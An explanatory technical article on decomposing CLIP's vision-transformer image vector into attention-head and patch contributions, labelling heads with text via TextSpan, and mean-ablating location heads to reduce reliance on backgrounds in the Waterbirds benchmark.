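# Labelling CLIP's attention heads and neurons with text, and removing the heads that carry spurious cues

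## What CLIP computes and how a background can mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. A picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" get similar vectors. People use CLIP to sort images into categories described in words, and as a component of systems that segment or generate images.

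CLIP's vector for an image is a sum of contributions from many components. Each contribution lies in the same space as the sentence vectors, so researchers can search for sentences that describe it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this for components called attention heads in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They then removed the heads whose descriptions named places, to make the model depend less on the background. On a benchmark of birds with swapped backgrounds, this raised accuracy where it had been lowest.

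### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that went with it. The image encoder and the text encoder have different insides, but each ends in a linear map (a matrix multiplication) that brings its output to a common length. The space that holds both kinds of vector is the joint image-text space. Closeness in it means cosine similarity:

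sim(I, t) = ⟨v(I), u(t)⟩ / (‖v(I)‖ · ‖u(t)‖)

Here v(I) is the vector of image I, u(t) is the vector of sentence t, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The formula's value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

CLIP trains on batches of N image-text pairs. The encoders compute the similarity of every image with every text, which fills an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss function scores each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these N texts goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question. This contrastive training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

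CLIP is trained only to match whole texts to images. Training therefore rewards using any image feature that helps find the matching text, even if a person wouldn't consider it part of the thing named. If pictures with "mallard" in the caption usually show a pond, the pond helps CLIP find the caption, and the loss does not distinguish the duck from the water.

After training, CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody chose in advance. This is zero-shot classification: one writes a sentence for each class, encodes the sentences, and gives an image the class whose sentence has the most similar vector. For a task with two kinds of bird the sentences might be "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". The length of the image vector affects both similarities equally, so the decision comes down to the sign of a single number, the margin:

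m(I) = ⟨v(I), û(waterbird) − û(landbird)⟩

where û is a sentence vector scaled to length one. A positive margin means "waterbird", a negative one "landbird". The classifier needs no training images of birds, and everything it has to go on about the two classes comes from the two sentences. In this case that is awkward, because both class names contain the name of a habitat. The vector for "a photo of a waterbird" may well lie close to pictures of water, with or without a bird.

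### The vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three vision transformers as image encoders for CLIP. Most work on labelling components concerns the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from a network for text in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020).

The image encoder first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image, for example, gives 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector to it that encodes the patch's position. The encoder then joins one more vector, the class token, to the sequence of patch vectors. The class token starts out the same for every image, and its final state becomes the image vector.

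The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks:

- The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the class token, a head computes a weight for every position in the sequence (the weights sum to one), applies its own linear map to the vector at each position, and adds up the weighted results. A head can thus gather information from the patches that show sky, say, and write it into the class token.
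- The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It has one layer of hidden units, and each hidden unit is a neuron.

The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons, for a total of 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number, both counted from 0, so L22H8 is head 8 in layer 22, the second-to-last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues studied ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, three vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The letter after "ViT" gives the model's size (Base, Large or Huge), and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels.

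Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. By the last layer, the class token equals its starting value plus the output of every attention block and every MLP block. The final map into the joint space is linear, so the image vector is also a sum, with one term for each block, and each attention block's term splits further into one for each head. Normalisation steps inside the network complicate the algebra a little, but the sum still holds. A component's direct contribution is its term in this sum, which is what it adds to the image vector without passing through later layers. This excludes any indirect influence the component has by changing what later layers receive.

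Each term is a vector in the joint image-text space, with 768 entries in ViT-L, so one can take its dot product with the vector of any sentence, as one does with a whole image. If a head's contribution has a large dot product with "photo taken at the seaside" for beach pictures and a small one for office pictures, that sentence is a candidate label for the head. Training fitted only the sum of the terms to captions, so a single head's output may not match any sentence that explains it. A label found this way is therefore a hypothesis that needs checking against images.

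The sum also shows how a background can mislead the classifier. For example, in a photo of a sparrow against the sea, heads that respond to the bird's shape might contribute −0.03 to the margin, correctly favouring "landbird", while heads that respond to the scene contribute +0.05 (these numbers are invented). If the other heads cancel out, the margin is +0.02 and the classifier answers "waterbird".

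### Waterbirds

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the class in the data but does not define it. Water behind a bird is usually good evidence that the bird is a gull and not a sparrow, but a gull over a forest is still a gull. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to measure how much a classifier relies on such a cue.

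They cut birds out of photographs from CUB, a collection of bird pictures with species labels and an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection, Places. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds. Every other species counts as a landbird.

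Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training split Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the birds of each class on the matching background. In the validation and test splits they divided each class evenly between land and water. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way of training robust classifiers without group labels, gives the full counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
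|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The test split is divided evenly so that accuracy on waterbirds on land can be measured more precisely. If the test set had kept the 95-to-5 ratio, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would stand on land, and an accuracy near 50% in that group would have a standard error of about six percentage points. With 642 images, the standard error is about two points.

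A classifier can have high average accuracy on data like these without having learned anything about birds. One that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 95% of images in the training proportions, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its average would fall to 50% on the balanced test set. Some bad classifiers would still have a high average there, though. One that always answers "landbird" would score 78%, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

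Sagawa and colleagues therefore use worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for the four groups. Both of the imaginary classifiers score zero. A real classifier shows the same pattern in a milder form. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. (They weight the test average by the training proportions, so the common groups count for more.) The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so this weakness did not show in its training accuracy.

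*ExMap* reports a cruder test of the same dependence, in which deleting the backgrounds from the test images lowered an ordinarily trained network's mean accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the training images included no birds on blank backgrounds, but a classifier that relied on the bird alone should have lost much less accuracy.

Unlike these networks, zero-shot CLIP never trains on Waterbirds, so it cannot have learned anything from the 95-to-5 split. Any link it makes between waterbirds and water must come from its own captioned training images or from the wording of the prompts. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of associations CLIP already has, and balancing the Waterbirds training split would not change the zero-shot result. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the dataset, and also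 includes a prompt that tells Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to ignore the background. CLIP treats a prompt as a caption rather than a command, so changing the inside of the image encoder is a more natural way to make it ignore the background.

### Removing a contribution

Removing a head from the sum means replacing its contribution with a fixed value, such as zero. Work on CLIP usually uses mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset, so that it no longer varies with the image.

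Zeroing a head and mean-ablating it have different effects whenever the head's average contribution is not zero. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from the researcher Neel Nanda of a head that adds 100 to every input. The 100 carries no information about the input, but the rest of the network depends on it, so zeroing the head could do great damage. A head's contribution can be written as a constant μ, its average, plus a deviation that depends on the image. Mean-ablation removes only the deviation, while zeroing also removes μ.

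In zero-shot classification, if one edits only direct contributions, the margins under zeroing and under mean-ablation differ by ⟨μ, û(waterbird) − û(landbird)⟩, which is the same for every image. Compared with mean-ablation, zeroing therefore shifts the boundary between the classes by a constant amount. This can raise accuracy on landbirds and lower it on waterbirds, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to any image's background. The mean μ also depends on which images are averaged. For their tests of whole layers, Gandelsman and colleagues used the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They describe the Waterbirds experiment as mean-ablation too, although they write "zeroing" in one of its table captions.

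Evidence from language models also favours the mean over zero, though the mean is not ideal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation deletes information and may also do harm by feeding the network a false or incoherent replacement value. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2-small, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation for the median component. Most of the apparent importance of a zeroed component therefore came from the zero itself. In their experiments, though, later layers received the altered value, which could disrupt their computation. An edit to a direct contribution in CLIP reaches no later layer, so the main concern is the shift of the boundary.

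Some researchers still prefer to set a head's output to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, does this as a simple test of how performance changes without a head, partly because mean-ablation showed little difference between groups of heads in preliminary trials.

The first step is to write the image vector as a sum of direct contributions and describe each head with the sentences that account for most of the variation in its output. The next is to check the descriptions against images and pick out the heads that carry the unwanted cue, which for Waterbirds are those that respond to location. Mean-ablation then removes those heads from the sum. The last step is to classify the images again with the same two prompts and compare the accuracy for each group.

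## Splitting the image vector into contributions of heads and patches

Gandelsman and colleagues run an image through CLIP once and split the resulting vector into contributions from the components that produced it. The split requires no training and is exact for that image, apart from one convention about normalisation.

### From blocks to heads and patches

Number the layers from 0 to L − 1, and let z(i, l) be the vector at position i as it enters layer l. Position 0 holds the class token and positions 1 to N hold the patches. In each layer the attention block adds a vector A(l) to the class token, and then the MLP block adds a vector M(l):

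z(0, l+1) = z(0, l) + A(l) + M(l)

The same equation holds for z(0, l), for z(0, l−1), and so on back to the start. Substituting each into the next "unrolls" the residual stream:

z(0, L) = z(0, 0) + Σ A(l) + Σ M(l), with both sums over l = 0, …, L − 1

The image vector v(I) is P · z(0, L), where P is the matrix that maps into the joint image-text space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

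v(I) = P·z(0, 0) + Σ P·A(l) + Σ P·M(l)

ViT-L has 24 layers, so the sum has 49 terms. The first is the starting value of the class token, which is the same for every image and so carries no information about any of them.

Each attention term splits further. A head h in layer l gives position i a weight α(i, l, h). The head also has a matrix W_VO(l, h), the product of two learned maps, which determines what it writes when it reads a given vector. The block's output at the class token is the sum of what all H heads write after reading all N + 1 positions:

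A(l) = Σ_h Σ_i α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · z(i, l)

Applying P to a single term of this double sum gives the smallest unit of the decomposition:

c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · z(i, l)

This is what head h of layer l adds to the image vector by reading position i. ViT-L has 24 × 16 heads and, at 224 × 224 pixels, 257 positions, so each image yields 98,688 such vectors, each with 768 entries. One can group them in two useful ways:

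- Adding over positions gives a head's contribution, c_head(l, h) = Σ_i c(i, l, h).
- Adding over layers and heads gives a patch's contribution, c_patch(i) = Σ_l Σ_h c(i, l, h).

One can compare a patch's contribution with sentence vectors in the same way as a head's.

Attention is not a linear function of the image, because the weights α depend on the image. The decomposition avoids this problem by using the weights the network computed for a given image. It therefore gives each head's contribution to that image's vector, but it cannot predict what the contribution would be if someone edited the image, for example by painting out the sea.

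### An invented case with two heads and two patches

Suppose a photo shows a sparrow against the sea, and the encoder splits it into two patches, one with the bird and one with the water. The encoder has one layer with two heads, and we ignore the MLP, the class token's own terms and normalisation. The joint space has two dimensions. The sentence vectors, scaled to length one, are (0.6, 0.8) for "a photo of a waterbird" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "a photo of a landbird". The first entry captures how the sentences differ, and the second captures what they share, including the mention of a bird.

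Each cell below shows an attention weight times the vector the head would write if it read only that patch:

| | Head A | Head B | Patch total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird patch | 0.8 × (−0.05, 0.10) = (−0.04, 0.08) | 0.2 × (0.00, 0.05) = (0.00, 0.01) | (−0.04, 0.09) |
| Sea patch | 0.2 × (0.10, 0.00) = (0.02, 0.00) | 0.8 × (0.05, 0.00) = (0.04, 0.00) | (0.06, 0.00) |
| Head total | (−0.02, 0.08) | (0.04, 0.01) | (0.02, 0.09) |

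The bottom right cell is the image vector, which is the sum of either the head contributions or the patch contributions. The difference between the two sentence vectors is (1.2, 0), so the margin is 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024. Because the margin is positive, the classifier wrongly labels the image "waterbird". Head A contributes −0.024 to the margin and head B contributes +0.048. When the margin is split by patches instead, the bird contributes −0.048 and the sea contributes +0.072.

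If we mean-ablate head B, replacing its contribution with its average over many images, say (0.01, 0.01), the image vector becomes (−0.01, 0.09), the margin falls to −0.012, and the answer changes to "landbird". Even in a network this small, removing head B doesn't remove all of the background's influence, because head A still gives a fifth of its attention to the water, which adds 0.02 to the first entry.

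### Layer normalisation and the length of the vector

The real encoder has one more step between the class token and P. It normalises the class token's final vector x by subtracting the mean μ of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. With γ and β for the two learned vectors and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this can be rearranged as

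LN(x) = [γ / √(σ² + ε)] ∗ x − [μγ / √(σ² + ε) − β]

where ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The trouble is that μ and σ depend on the whole of x, and so on every component at once. Gandelsman and colleagues record both numbers during the forward pass and then treat them as fixed. The first bracket becomes a set of multipliers that they absorb into P, so each image in effect has its own slightly different P. The second bracket is a vector that belongs to no component in particular, and they share it equally among all the c(i, l, h).

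Sharing the constant equally, so that each head in ViT-L receives 1/384 of it, is a convention, and another rule would give slightly different contributions. The choice makes little difference to mean-ablation, which leaves a component's average in place. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) do the same for neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, and note that most of the extra terms are constant biases that subtracting a mean removes.

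Treating σ as fixed is a more substantial choice, because deleting a head's output before the normalisation would change σ and so rescale everything else. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) includes a related check in a language model. It compares the contributions obtained by applying the final map to a neuron's output with the effects of altering only the neuron's direct path to the output. For the neurons it examines, the two methods differ only in magnitude. This is reassuring about the direction of each component's contribution, but less so about its size.

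An error in the standard deviation σ has a limited effect on zero-shot classification. σ is a single positive number that scales every component's contribution equally, but it does not affect the part of the margin that comes from β. A wrong σ can therefore change the answer only for an image where the β part and the rest of the margin have opposite signs. The normalisations at the input to each attention and MLP block do not cause this problem, because the decomposition sums the blocks' outputs, regardless of how their inputs were computed. In the formula for c(i, l, h), z(i, l) is the normalised vector.

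The length of the image vector also depends on all components together. It drops out of a choice between two classes, and the same holds for any number. The cosine score of class k is

⟨v(I), û(k)⟩ / ‖v(I)‖

and the denominator contains no k, so the class with the largest dot product also has the largest cosine. In the invented case the dot products are 0.084 for "waterbird" and 0.060 for "landbird", and the vector's length is about 0.092. The cosines are about 0.91 and 0.65, in the same order. An ablation changes the length, but again by the same factor for every class. One can therefore drop the length and work with dot products, which do split into a sum over components.

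This holds only when comparing classes for one image. If we instead rank many images by their similarity to one sentence, differences in the lengths of the image vectors can change the ranking.

### Which components have a direct effect

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms in the sum CLIP needs to classify ImageNet photographs. They mean-ablated the direct contributions of chosen components and remeasured zero-shot accuracy. Mean-ablating every term would give all images the same vector and therefore the same class, so accuracy would fall to 0.1%, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

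Replacing all the MLP terms at once cost between one and three percentage points. The researchers also replaced the part that the attention heads draw from position 0, the class token itself, first alone and then together with the MLPs:

| Model | Nothing replaced | All MLPs | Class token's part of attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
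| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Almost all of the information that separates the classes therefore enters the final sum through attention heads reading patches.

The researchers replaced more and more of the attention blocks, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and replacing those reduced it drastically. In ViT-L these are layers 20 to 23, which contain 64 of the 384 heads, so anyone looking for heads that carry a background cue directly into the image vector can start with those 64. Gandelsman and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that OpenAI's smaller ViT-B-32 has a similar pattern, with the largest direct effects coming from layers 9 to 11, the last three of twelve.

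Mean-ablation removes only the variation in a component's contribution across images, so the MLPs' contributions may be large even though ablating them causes only a small drop. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of CLIP's MLPs as close to constant, and a block can add the same long vector to every image without helping to tell images apart.

The result also depends on the task. ImageNet accuracy measures how often the model ranks the right class first among 1,000 kinds of object. If a component's direct contribution varies mainly with the lighting, for example, removing that variation could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged but still affect performance on another test. The ablations justify concentrating on the late heads for object classification. Doing the same for Waterbirds, where the model chooses between two kinds of bird, is a reasonable starting point but still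 an assumption.

### What a direct effect leaves out

A direct contribution leaves out a component's indirect effect, which is everything the component changes by altering what later layers read.

If an early head responds to water, its direct contribution is the output it writes to the class token, multiplied by P. That output may also change what later heads and MLPs do when they read the class token, but the direct contribution doesn't include this effect. The head also writes to every patch position, and none of that output is in its direct contribution because only the class token reaches P. If a head in layer 22 reads the information about water from one of those patches, the decomposition attributes the resulting contribution to the head in layer 22.

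The small direct effects of the early layers are therefore a poor measure of how much CLIP needs them, because the late heads can only gather information that earlier layers have produced. Much of the MLPs' effect may likewise come from changing what later attention heads pass on. The 2024 paper isolates this indirect effect to label individual neurons.

The omission matters when removing a background cue. Replacing the direct contribution of a location head in layer 20 doesn't change what the heads in layers 21 to 23 computed from its original output, so that information stays in the sum. Heads in the last layer are a simpler case, because the last MLP is the only later block that uses their output.

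Measuring a component's indirect effect requires changing its output inside the network and running the later layers again. This captures more of the component's influence, but the result can be hard to interpret. Later components often compensate for a removed one, which is called self-repair, so an important component may appear unnecessary. Gandelsman and colleagues give this as a reason why such interventions can hide what CLIP's neurons do. Edits to direct contributions avoid the problem because they don't affect later layers, but Gandelsman and colleagues say that ignoring indirect effects is a limitation of their 2023 method.

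### Heatmaps over patches

Grouping the terms by patch shows where in the image the direct contributions come from. For a sentence t, each patch has the score

s(i, t) = ⟨c_patch(i), u(t)⟩

The scores form a heatmap when laid out on the grid of patches (16 × 16 in ViT-L). Gandelsman and colleagues leave out position 0 because its contribution had little effect on accuracy. They also subtract the average heatmap over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes, which removes the part of the scores that would appear for any class name.

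To test the heatmaps, they used them to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet images. For each image, they made a heatmap for "An image of a" followed by the class name, counted pixels above a threshold as object and the rest as background, and compared the result with a hand-made outline. They report three measures. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels classified correctly. mIoU (mean intersection over union) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, then averaged. mAP (mean average precision) measures how well the heatmap ranks object pixels above background pixels, without fixing a threshold.

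The patch heatmaps scored 75.21 on pixel accuracy, 54.50 on mIoU and 81.61 on mAP, compared with 70.27, 47.47 and 78.29 for the best earlier method on each measure. In the 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues report 76.5, 58.1 and 84.1 for the same kind of heatmap, and slightly higher scores (78.1, 59.0 and 84.9) for a new method that uses neurons. Some older methods score higher in the 2024 paper and others lower. For instance, the pixel accuracy of a map made from raw attention weights rose from 65.67 to 69.6. The figures are therefore best compared within each paper, and in both, the patch heatmaps beat the older methods on all three measures. Gandelsman and colleagues also note in the 2024 paper that the patch heatmaps tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object and miss some of the rest.

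One can also draw a heatmap for a single head from c(i, l, h). For a photo of Paris, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" best matched the output of head L22H13, and that the match came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. Such a map helps show whether a location head is responding to a landmark, the sky or something else.

These scores measure how well a heatmap covers the named object, not whether it covers what the classifier relied on. The two probably coincide for most ImageNet photographs, but they should differ when a background misleads the classifier. An accurate heatmap of such an error would highlight the background and so score badly as an outline of the object.

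By layer 20, the vector at a patch position has been through 20 rounds of attention, so it may contain information from anywhere in the picture. A bright patch on the bird means that late heads read that position, but the vector there could also include information about the sea.

### A comparison on misclassified birds

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that the patch heatmaps miss the background in the cases where it matters. They compared the heatmaps with maps from their own method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), on Waterbirds images that CLIP had misclassified.

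CCI groups an image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, seven by default, so that the water might form one cluster and the bird another. For each cluster k, it prevents attention from reading the patches in that cluster and computes the image's similarity to the text again. The cluster's importance is the drop in similarity, divided by the sum of the drops for all clusters:

w(k) = (s − s(k)) / Σ_j (s − s(j))

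Here s is the original cosine similarity and s(k) is the similarity with cluster k hidden. Every patch in a cluster receives the same importance.

On the misclassified images, the patch heatmaps concentrated on the bird, while the CCI maps spread over the background. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that mean attention to the background was 0.1639 for CCI, almost four times the 0.0423 for the patch heatmaps. An automatic segmentation model separated the bird from the background for this measurement. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CCI is better at diagnosing reliance on the background.

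This large difference is a good reason not to treat a heatmap centred on the bird as proof that CLIP used the bird. It is harder to say whether the CCI maps are more accurate, because a map that spread its weight evenly over every image would also give the background a high score, and the score depends on how each map is scaled. The comparison also assumes that the background caused the errors. This is plausible for Waterbirds, but Agarwal and colleagues warn against inferring background reliance from errors alone. By their CCI-based count, the background caused only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet.

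A heatmap also depends on the text it is drawn for. When Agarwal and colleagues analyse errors on other datasets, they draw maps for the class that CLIP predicted. Doing this with patch heatmaps on Waterbirds can make the bird look important simply because the word "waterbird" describes a bird. In the invented case above, the bird patch is brighter than the sea patch in the "waterbird" heatmap, with a score of 0.048 against 0.036. But for "landbird", the bird patch scores 0.096 and the sea patch −0.036. Subtracting the "landbird" heatmap from the "waterbird" one gives −0.048 on the bird and +0.072 on the sea, which correctly shows that the sea caused the error. Gandelsman and colleagues draw such difference maps for pairs of descriptions. These maps are the right ones for a two-class problem because their patch scores are parts of the margin.

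The two methods may also disagree because they measure different quantities. A patch heatmap divides up direct contributions, while CCI hides patches and measures how the similarity changes. If information about the water moves to the bird's patches in early layers and late heads use it there, the heatmap will be bright on the bird, but hiding the water from the start will still lower the similarity. Both maps would then be correct. How far this explains the disagreement depends on where CCI hides the patches, and *Concept Regions Matter* describes this inconsistently. Its main text says the patches are masked at every layer, which would also block the early movement of information. Its supplement says they are masked only in the final block, which is too late to block information that has already moved to other patches. In both versions, the remaining patches receive the attention that the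 hidden ones lose, so the intervention does more than subtract a term from a sum.

A deletion test could help to settle the matter. It involves replacing the pixels that a map ranks highest with random noise, a few at a time, and measuring how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, where CCI had an area under the accuracy curve of 0.1809, against 0.2464 for the next best method (lower is better). They did not test the patch heatmaps this way. An equivalent test on misclassified Waterbirds images would be to delete the regions that each map highlights as the source of the error and count how often the classifier's answer changes to the correct bird.

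## Finding text descriptions for a head

Gandelsman and colleagues describe a head by finding sentences whose vectors account for most of the variation in its contribution across images. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks these sentences one at a time from a prepared list called the text pool.

TextSpan ignores a head's average contribution, so it describes the same part of the head's output that mean-ablation later deletes.

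### From principal components to sentences

Running K images through CLIP gives K contributions from a single head, c_1, …, c_K, with average c_avg. The standard way to summarise such vectors is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. PCA has an exact solution that takes little compute to find.

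For a head in ViT-L, though, each of these directions is a list of 768 numbers with no text label. PCA takes no account of language, so a search for the nearest sentence afterwards may find nothing close. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) describes this problem for directions taken from a head's weights. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool of descriptions contains only "red" and "apple", the search returns one of the two and loses the combination.

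Finding a head's principal component first and then looking up text to describe it works for some heads. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) took the first principal component of each of the 64 late heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L and searched Gandelsman and colleagues' pool for five sentences that together approximate it. For L22H8, whose TextSpan descriptions are all about letters of the alphabet, the two methods returned extremely similar lists. For L20H8, the lists differed substantially and shared only a broad theme. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of what some heads specialise in, but that other heads' specialisation is spread over several components.

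TextSpan instead considers only directions that already have names. For a set of sentences T, let Proj_T be the projection onto the space that their vectors span. The variance explained by T is

V(T) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

and the aim is to find the m sentences that make V(T) as large as possible. This problem has no exact formula like the one for PCA, and trying every set is out of the question, since there are more than 10^130 ways to choose 60 sentences from a pool of 3,498. TextSpan therefore searches greedily. It picks the best single sentence, then the best addition to it, and never revisits a choice.

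### The algorithm

TextSpan takes the following inputs:

- a matrix C with K rows, which are the head's contributions for the K images
- a matrix R with M rows, which are the vectors of the M sentences in the pool
- the number m of sentences to pick

The method first projects each row of R onto the head's output space, which is the span of the rows of C. In ViT-L, a head's matrix W_VO has rank 64, so, apart from bias and normalisation terms, everything the head can contribute lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional joint space. The projection discards the part of a sentence's vector that is at right angles to all of the head's contributions. A vector pointing in a random direction would keep about 8% of its squared length.

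Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute D = R·Cᵀ. Row j of D holds the dot products of sentence j with the head's contribution for every image.
2. Compute the variance of each row, and pick the sentence j* whose row has the largest.
3. Remove the direction r of the picked sentence from every contribution: c_k ← c_k − (⟨c_k, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) · r
4. Remove the same direction from every sentence vector in R.

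After m rounds, the procedure has produced an ordered list of m sentences. Adding up the parts removed in step 3 gives C′, an approximation of the head's original contributions.

Step 3 stops the list from filling up with near-synonyms. Once the list includes "photo taken at the seaside", a sentence about beaches explains little of the remaining variance. Step 4 keeps each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, so the variances they explain can be added.

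Basile and colleagues prove that, apart from two small changes, TextSpan is equivalent to Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, an older signal-processing method that approximates many signals at once with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. TextSpan first projects the dictionary onto the head's output space, and it ranks entries by variance where the older method adds up absolute values. The proof also clarifies the effect of step 4. After step 3, the contributions are at right angles to every sentence already picked, so their dot products with a sentence are the same whether or not step 4 has trimmed that sentence's vector. Trimming therefore affects only which direction step 3 then removes, not which sentence is picked next.

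Variance also doesn't depend on the sign of a deviation, so TextSpan can pick a sentence in a given round because some images score far above the average on it, because others score far below, or both. Its description therefore labels an axis, and an image at the far negative end need not show anything the sentence mentions.

### Four images and three sentences

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are the two-dimensional vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, and their total variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The pool has three descriptions with vectors of length one: "red" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "sunset" at (0.8, 0.6).

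The dot products with "red" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 2. Those with "sunset" are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, with a variance of 1.46. The table gives the scores for the full pool, and then for a pool without "red":

| | "red" | "beach" | "sunset" | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, round 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | "red" |
| Full pool, round 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | "beach" |
| Without "red", round 1 | – | 0.5 | 1.46 | "sunset" |
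| Without "red", round 2 | – | 0.67 | 0 | "beach" |

With the full pool, "red" comes first and explains 2 / 2.5 = 80% of the variance. Removing its direction leaves contributions of (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "beach" explains the remaining 20%.

Without "red" in the pool, the first label becomes "sunset", which explains 58% of the variance. The head hasn't changed, but someone who reads "sunset, beach" would probably think it responds to seaside scenery, when most of its variation is about redness.

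The second label also changes its meaning. Step 4 reduced the vector of "beach" from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64), which points partly away from red. Along this new direction, the image with contribution (−2, 0) scores 0.96, while the one with contribution (0, 1) scores only 0.64, even though it is the one that matches "beach". The label now stands for something like "beach, and not red". In a real list of 60, each sentence after the first likewise stands for what remains of its vector after the parts it shares with earlier sentences are removed.

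### A preference for sentences that fit the head's output space

The scores in step 2 differ slightly from the objective V(T). This is an inference from the published pseudocode, not a point that comes from Gandelsman and colleagues. If a sentence's projected vector is r, the variance it explains on its own is

V = Var(⟨c, r⟩) / ‖r‖²

but step 2 compares Var(⟨c, r⟩) without dividing by ‖r‖². The score therefore equals the explained variance multiplied by ‖r‖². If all sentence vectors start at length one, ‖r‖² is the share of the sentence's squared length that survives the projection.

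In the second round of the invented case, with "red" removed, the vectors of "beach" and "sunset" have shrunk to (0, 1) and (0, 0.6). They point the same way, so either would explain all of the remaining variance, but "beach" scores 0.5 and "sunset" only 0.18 because its vector is shorter. A sentence can even score lower than one that explains less variance. For example, a sentence that explains a variance of 1 and has half its squared length left scores 0.5, while one that explains a variance of 2 but has only a fifth left scores 0.4.

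This preference may be a good one. A sentence that lies mostly outside the head's output space is largely about things the head cannot represent, so it would be an odd description even if the small part inside lined up well. But the preference is another reason, besides the greedy search, that TextSpan only approximates its stated objective. Rescaling the rows of R to length one before each round and comparing the resulting lists with the originals would show how much this matters.

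### Where the sentences come from

TextSpan can return only sentences that are in its pool, so Gandelsman and colleagues needed a pool that covered a wide range of image properties. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic characteristics that could describe almost any photograph, one at a time, and gave it sample phrases such as "Warm indoor scene". They then looked for patterns in the answers and asked for more examples of those patterns, such as more colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

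They compared it with three alternatives:

- 28,767 class-specific sentences. For each ImageNet class, ChatGPT had to give 40 characteristics true of almost all images of the class, without naming the class.
- The 3,498 most common English words, according to counts from a large web corpus.
- 3,498 random vectors, which correspond to no text at all.

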